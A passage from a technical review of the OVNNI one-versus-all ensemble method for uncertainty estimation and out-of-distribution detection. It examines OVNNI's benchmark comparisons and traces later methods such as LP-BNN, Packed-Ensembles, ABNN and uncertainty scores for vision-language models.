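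The mixed measure also depends on the proportion of unknown pictures, which is 72% here. By the same rough arithmetic, Deep Ensembles would have a lower mixed ECE than OVNNI only if fewer than about 2% of the pictures were unknown.

"Real ECE" reflects ordinary calibration on the known classes. Deep Ensembles does best, but OVNNI does better than MCP and much better than the OVA ensemble, which has 0.0803. The class weighting in OVA training pushes scores up and multiplication pushes them down, so the two errors probably partly cancel. The poster gives no "Real ECE" for the other four tests.

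Most pixels in the segmentation tests belong to known classes, so unknown objects affect the ECE less. OVNNI has a much lower ECE than Deep Ensembles on CamVid (0.025 against 0.112) and BDD-Anomaly (0.081 against 0.170), and the two are close on StreetHazards (0.048 against 0.051). On BDD-Anomaly, OVNNI is much better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, with an AUC of 91.9% against 85.5%. It hardly differs from Deep Ensembles in detecting motorcycles and trains, so this gain must come from other pixels. These may be misclassified pixels of known classes or, if the evaluation included them, unlabelled parts of the images.

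### Reused baselines and unequal ensembles

Four of the five tests repeat experiments from the TRADI paper. On the digits, CamVid, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly, the detection and ECE figures for MCP, Monte Carlo Dropout, Deep Ensembles and TRADI are identical to those in the TRADI paper, so Franchi and colleagues almost certainly reused them. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but it means the rival methods kept the earlier study's ensemble sizes.

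Franchi and colleagues report equal model counts, but only the rival methods could have had the same number of models; OVNNI's count was different. In the digit test, Deep Ensembles had 20 networks, while OVNNI needs 11. On StreetHazards, which has 12 known classes, OVNNI needs 13, while Deep Ensembles presumably had ten, since it took ten times as long to train as one network.

The difference in numbers is too small to explain much, and in the digit test it favours Deep Ensembles, but it does affect training time. If each binary network takes as long to train as the ordinary one, OVNNI needs about 172 hours on StreetHazards, compared with 132 for Deep Ensembles.

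CIFAR-10 is the exception, because the TRADI paper used a different network for that dataset and did not test it on unknown images. The authors therefore had to produce new results for the competing methods, and Deep Ensembles won this test. One result is not enough to show that new baselines would have done better on the other datasets, but it makes the reused figures weaker evidence of state-of-the-art performance.

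In the CIFAR-10 comparison, Monte Carlo Dropout has the same accuracy, error-detection scores and calibration errors as MCP, down to the last digit. Switching off random units should change at least some of these figures. The dropout may have been inactive, since the method requires dropout layers that many networks lack. Whatever the cause, these results are little help in comparing Monte Carlo Dropout with OVNNI on this dataset.

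### Variation between training runs

The poster has no error bars. Its captions describe the results as averages over three training runs from different random starts, but the five authors may have copied this wording from their poster on LP-BNN, another of their methods, which they presented at the same meetup. One caption mentions CIFAR-100, which does not appear in the table, and the text above the results refers to LP-BNN.

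Results could vary substantially between runs. In the digit test, the mixed ECE is 0.305 for the single network and 0.462 for Deep Ensembles. The same arithmetic as before gives average confidences on letters of about 0.47 and 0.70, respectively. Averaging predictions cannot make an ensemble more confident than its members are on average, so the single network must have been far less confident than a typical member, either by chance or because its training differed.

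*Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* (2020), the LP-BNN paper by the same authors, reports new MCP results averaged over three seeds. The AUC is 86.6% on StreetHazards and 85.2% on BDD-Anomaly, compared with 88.7% and 86.0% on the OVNNI poster. TRADI scores below MCP on BDD-Anomaly in the new results, but scored slightly above it in the earlier ones. Random variation may not be the only cause, because the authors may have changed the network or the training.

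Both shifts are larger than OVNNI's AUC lead over Deep Ensembles, which is 1.2 percentage points on StreetHazards and 0.2 on BDD-Anomaly. However, MCP's AUPR on StreetHazards was 6.9% in both sets of results, so OVNNI's 12.6% there is less likely to be due to chance in one training run.

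## One-versus-all uncertainty and the group's methods after OVNNI

In July 2020, a month after the OVNNI preprint, Padhy and colleagues at Google presented a less computationally demanding form of one-versus-all classification at a workshop. They cite OVNNI as a recent study of the same idea, but they train a single network with K yes/no outputs, one for each class.

### One network with K yes/no outputs

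The network computes a logit $z_k$ for each class as usual. It then passes each logit through its own sigmoid function instead of a softmax over all of them:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

With sigmoids, each probability depends only on its own logit, so the probabilities need not sum to one. In the earlier example, softmax gave the cat photograph and the house number the same "cat" probability, but sigmoids would turn their top logits, 4 and −3, into 0.98 and 0.05.

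For a picture of class k, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_k - \sum_{j \neq k} \log(1 - p_j)$$

The first term penalises a low probability for the right class, and the sum penalises high probabilities for the wrong ones. If the outputs for a cat photograph are 0.9 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the loss is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.105, about 0.43. Every picture trains all K outputs at once, so one training run is enough. But the outputs share every layer except the last, so they probably share more mistakes than OVNNI's separate networks do.

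When Padhy and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN house numbers as the unknown images, the AUC rose from 70.3% with softmax to 89.3% with sigmoids. When they trained on CIFAR-100, it rose only from 64.2% to 67.0% with SVHN as the unknown set, and from 80.0% to 80.2% with CIFAR-10. None of OVNNI's tests has more than 17 known classes, so these discouraging CIFAR-100 results are the closest evidence on how well one-versus-all detection works with a hundred.

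The 70.3% baseline is also suspiciously low. According to the results table's caption, the network is Wide ResNet 28-10, a large design that reaches 93% or more with plain softmax in later papers. According to the caption of the matching histograms, it is ResNet-20, which is much smaller. Whichever network was used, part of the 19-point gain may come from a weak baseline.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the sigmoid network was about as accurate as softmax and better calibrated on artificially corrupted pictures. This is evidence that one-versus-all training can scale, but the test did not include unknown classes.

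Padhy and colleagues also tried to make confidence fall with distance from the training data. For each class, the network learns a centre in the space of its last-layer features. The distance $d_k$ between a picture's features and that centre determines the probability:

$$p_k = \frac{2}{1 + e^{d_k}}$$

A picture exactly at the centre gets 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance grows. (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would give probabilities above one, but its text implies the form shown here.)

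This variant had the best calibration on corrupted CIFAR pictures but the worst OOD detection. After training on CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers with an AUC of 61.9%, well below softmax. Padhy and colleagues traced this to misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures, which got confidence scores as low as those of the house numbers. AUC counts those pictures as known, so the overlap lowers the score. The overlap would not matter to a user who wants to discard every unreliable answer, whether the picture is OOD or misclassified.

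The distance variant was also less accurate than softmax on ImageNet. Padhy and colleagues suspect that each training batch had too few pictures per class for the model to learn good centres, since a batch of 4,096 pictures has only about four for each of the 1,000 classes.

### LP-BNN

Franchi, Bursuc and their three co-authors went back to networks that choose among all the classes, and looked for ways to make ensembles of them cheaper. In December 2020 they proposed LP-BNN, short for latent-posterior Bayesian neural network. It builds on BatchEnsemble, a method by Wen and colleagues in which the members of an ensemble share most of their weights. Member j's weights in a layer are

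$$W_j = W_{\text{share}} \odot (r_j s_j^{\top})$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each member multiplies every shared weight by two of its own numbers, one for the weight's input and one for its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers.

LP-BNN makes the vector $r_j$ random. In each layer, a small network called a variational autoencoder compresses $r_j$ into a normal distribution over fewer numbers, draws a sample and expands it into a new version of $r_j$. All the entries come from the same sample, so they vary together, a dependency that many other Bayesian methods ignore. At test time, LP-BNN typically draws weights for four members and averages their softmax outputs.

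On StreetHazards, LP-BNN took 1.33 times as long as a single network for one pass through the training data, compared with 4 times for Deep Ensembles. The saving was smaller at test time, when LP-BNN took 0.57 seconds per image, compared with 0.21 for a single network and 0.84 for Deep Ensembles.

In the classification test in *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification*, Deep Ensembles detected unknown pictures better than LP-BNN, with an AUC of 98.0% compared with 96.9% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. LP-BNN was better calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, with a calibration error of 0.120 compared with 0.141. On StreetHazards, LP-BNN had a slightly higher AUC than Deep Ensembles (88.3% against 87.9%) but a lower AUPR (7.2% against 8.3%).

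### Packed-Ensembles

In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) put several small classifiers inside one network. A convolutional layer normally connects every input channel to every output channel. Grouped convolution splits the channels into M groups and connects each output only to inputs in its own group. If every layer keeps the groups separate, M independent subnetworks run in parallel in a single pass.

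Splitting alone would leave each subnetwork very narrow, so Laurent and colleagues widen them by a factor α. Each subnetwork's layer then has (α/M)² as many weights as the original, and M of them together have α²/M. Splitting each subnetwork's channels into γ further groups divides this by γ:

$$\frac{\text{weights in a packed layer}}{\text{weights in the original layer}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}$$

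With M = 4 and α = γ = 2, a packed layer has half as many weights as the original layer. The full ResNet-50 version has 14.6 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million for one ordinary network and 94.1 million for a Deep Ensemble of four.

This smaller network had an AUC of 95.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, slightly above the 94.7% of Deep Ensembles. The approach needs a large enough network to divide. With the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it scored 79.8%, below the 82.4% of Deep Ensembles.

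Laurent and colleagues also studied what makes the subnetworks differ. They varied the random starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the tiny numerical randomness in the training computations. One of these sources was often enough to produce sufficient diversity, even when it was only the numerical randomness. This weakens one argument for OVNNI, that training on different labellings gives an ensemble the diversity it needs. However, they did not test different labellings, which might still produce a more useful kind of diversity.

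### ABNN

The next method starts from a network that somebody has already trained. Franchi, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *Make Me a BNN*, call it ABNN, for adaptable Bayesian neural network. Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard mean and spread, then multiply by a learned number γ and add another, β. (This γ is unrelated to the one in Packed-Ensembles.) ABNN adds random noise to the multiplication:

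$$\text{output} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}\,\gamma\,(1 + \varepsilon) + \beta$$

Here h is the incoming value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation used for rescaling, and ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. If the rescaled value is 2, with γ = 1 and β = 0, a draw of 0.3 gives 2.6 and a draw of −0.5 gives 1. Repeated passes therefore give different predictions for the same picture, and ABNN averages them.

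After adding the noise, Franchi and colleagues retrain only γ and β for a few passes through the training data (epochs). They usually make three or four copies this way from the same starting network. To keep the copies different, they give each one random class weights in its loss, so one might emphasise cats and another trucks. This weighting is the closest the later methods come to OVNNI's specialised networks, although every ABNN copy still chooses among all the classes.

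With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ABNN took 2.0 hours to train, including the original network, compared with 6.8 for Deep Ensembles. Both had an AUC of 94.7% for detecting house numbers. On MUAD, a street-scene dataset that the group published in 2022, ABNN had a higher AUC than Deep Ensembles (91.6% against 87.1%) but a lower AUPR (24.4% against 28.0%). Franchi and colleagues put the standard deviation of ABNN's results between runs at five times that of a single network.

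### What the group kept from OVNNI

LP-BNN, Packed-Ensembles and ABNN all average several predictions, and none trains on outliers. LP-BNN and ABNN also keep OVNNI's tests on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. None of the three methods uses one-versus-all labels or multiplies the scores of two kinds of classifier.

The papers on these methods don't cite OVNNI or use it as a baseline, even though the LP-BNN and ABNN papers both test the older TRADI. They give no reason for leaving it out. A plausible reason is that OVNNI would take too much compute to be practical on ImageNet, where the group tested Packed-Ensembles and ABNN. But that doesn't explain why OVNNI is missing from the street-scene tests, for which the group had already trained it.

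That omission matters because OVNNI's AUPR on StreetHazards is 12.6%, while the highest in the LP-BNN and ABNN papers is 8.3%, from Deep Ensembles. The later experiments use a different segmentation network, so only a new test could show whether OVNNI would still score highest.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

The LP-BNN paper replaces PSPNet, the network in OVNNI's StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly tests, with DeepLabv3+. It argues that PSPNet already does a form of ensembling by combining image scales, which can obscure how much an uncertainty method contributes. The switch probably explains part of the drop in MCP's scores between the two papers.

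Training affects the AUC at least as much as the choice of network. The table gives AUCs in per cent from five papers on the same task, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the unknown.

| Source | Network | MCP | Deep Ensembles | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVNNI preprint | ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| Padhy and colleagues | Wide ResNet 28-10, by the table's caption | 70.3 | not tested | 89.3 |
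| LP-BNN paper | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| Laurent and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| ABNN paper | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 96.9 |

Plain MCP ranges from 70.3% to 96.0%, a spread larger than any proposed method's gain over its own baseline. The two ResNet-50 rows are the most informative for OVNNI. In the 2022 experiments, a single network reached 91.9%, almost the same as OVNNI's 92.2% with eleven networks in 2020. Deep Ensembles improved by less than two points between the same two papers. Most of OVNNI's advantage over MCP on this task may therefore depend on how the baseline was trained. Better training might have raised OVNNI's score too, but nobody appears to have tried it.

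The same method can score differently in two papers from the same group. LP-BNN on Wide ResNet 28-10 has an AUC of 96.9% in its own paper and 91.2% in the ABNN paper. The order of training times on CIFAR-10 also reverses. The LP-BNN paper gives 26.5 hours for LP-BNN and 52 for Deep Ensembles, while the ABNN paper gives 23.3 and 16.6. BatchEnsemble, which has no autoencoders, is also slower than Deep Ensembles in the ABNN paper, at 25.6 hours, so LP-BNN's autoencoders probably don't explain the reversal.

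### Uncertainty estimation in 2025 and 2026

In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (November 2025) describe the group's software library, which lets researchers train and test many methods with the same code. The paper lists LP-BNN and Packed-Ensembles among the library's methods, along with Deep Ensembles, BatchEnsemble and Monte Carlo Dropout. It does not list or cite OVNNI.

In the group's own tests on MUAD, with four members in every ensemble, Deep Ensembles still had the best AUC and AUPR, at 84.0% and 22.5%, compared with 81.3% and 18.9% for a single network. Packed-Ensembles reached 82.6% and 20.4% with a quarter of the parameters of Deep Ensembles.

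The gains are smaller on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. For unknown pictures very different from the training data, Lafage and colleagues report an AUC of 90.8% for one network and 92.1% for Deep Ensembles. For unknown pictures that more closely resemble the known classes, the figures are 78.0% and 78.8%. Packed-Ensembles, which had succeeded with older networks, did worse than the single network in both cases. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of Deep Ensembles but also lowered their AUC on the very different pictures to 91.2%, so better calibration on known data does not always mean better OOD detection.

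*probly* (2026) also finds that Deep Ensembles clearly outperform a single ResNet-50 at detecting unknown pictures on ImageNet. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) finds that mutual information, which measures how much the members of an ensemble disagree, is the best of three measures of epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection on CIFAR-10. OVNNI cannot use this measure in its usual form, because each of its binary networks separates a different class from the rest.

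Many current detectors avoid ensembles and compute a new score from one trained network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares its method with eleven others, following OpenOOD, a benchmark that fixes which datasets count as unknown. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it uses six unknown datasets, whereas the OVNNI paper used only SVHN. The eleven other methods include MCP but not OVNNI.

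Testing on several unknown datasets matters because a detector can do well on one and badly on another. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a detector that compares each picture's features with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data has an average AUC of 83.2% over six unknown datasets, against 76.9% for MCP. It beats MCP on SVHN, 90.7% to 78.5%, but trails it on CIFAR-10, 74.0% to 78.0%.

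No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to test or extend OVNNI. The wider idea of measuring uncertainty through yes/no tasks is still in use. For example, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) applies it to classes with a natural order.

Franchi and Bursuc have meanwhile moved on to models that answer questions about pictures in free text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so OVNNI's one network per class has no direct equivalent. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question several times and measure how far its answers agree in meaning. They turn each answer into a vector and build a matrix of the similarities between every pair. The matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that summarise its structure, show how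 the answers divide into groups. If seven of ten answers mean "Paris" and three mean "Las Vegas", a perfect similarity measure would give eigenvalues of 7 and 3, with the other eight equal to zero.

A second model, trained on labelled examples, uses these eigenvalues to predict whether the answers are likely to be correct. 200 labelled examples are enough for it to work well. The method had the best average results over six models and eight datasets. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose internal values are hidden. But agreement is imperfect evidence, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

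In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) present a later method that needs no extra training. It weights the model's uncertainty about each token (a word or piece of a word) by how strongly that token is grounded in the picture. They report that this often improves on existing token-based scores.
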